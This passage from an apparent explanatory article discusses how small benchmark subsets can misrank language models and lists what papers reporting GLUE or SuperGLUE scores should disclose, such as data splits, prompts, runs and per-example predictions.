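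A subset of a benchmark can rank models in the wrong order even when its scores are roughly right. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how often small subsets rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 questions, no method of choosing ten questions correctly ordered models 3.5 points apart at least 80% of the time. Ordering models with similar scores often required 250 questions. At that size, random selection worked about as well as the more elaborate methods.

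### What to state beside a score

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing information. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that public scores may differ in prompting, evaluation software and benchmark version, among other things. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a shared format and a public repository for results, including results on individual examples. Card and colleagues recommend that developers also release their final fine-tuned models.

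A paper that reports a GLUE or SuperGLUE score should state:

- whether the score comes from the official test set, the development set or part of one, and how many examples each task has
- any rule for removing or changing examples, and whether it also applied to the training data
- how many labelled examples the model learned from or had in its prompt, including examples from other tasks such as MNLI
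- the metric and score for every task, the tasks in the average, and the score for always giving the most common answer
- the input format or prompt, the method of turning the model's output into a label, and the version of the evaluation software
- how many runs the researchers did, and which examples they used to choose between them
- which of the competing scores they produced themselves and which they copied from other papers
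- where readers can download the model's prediction for every example
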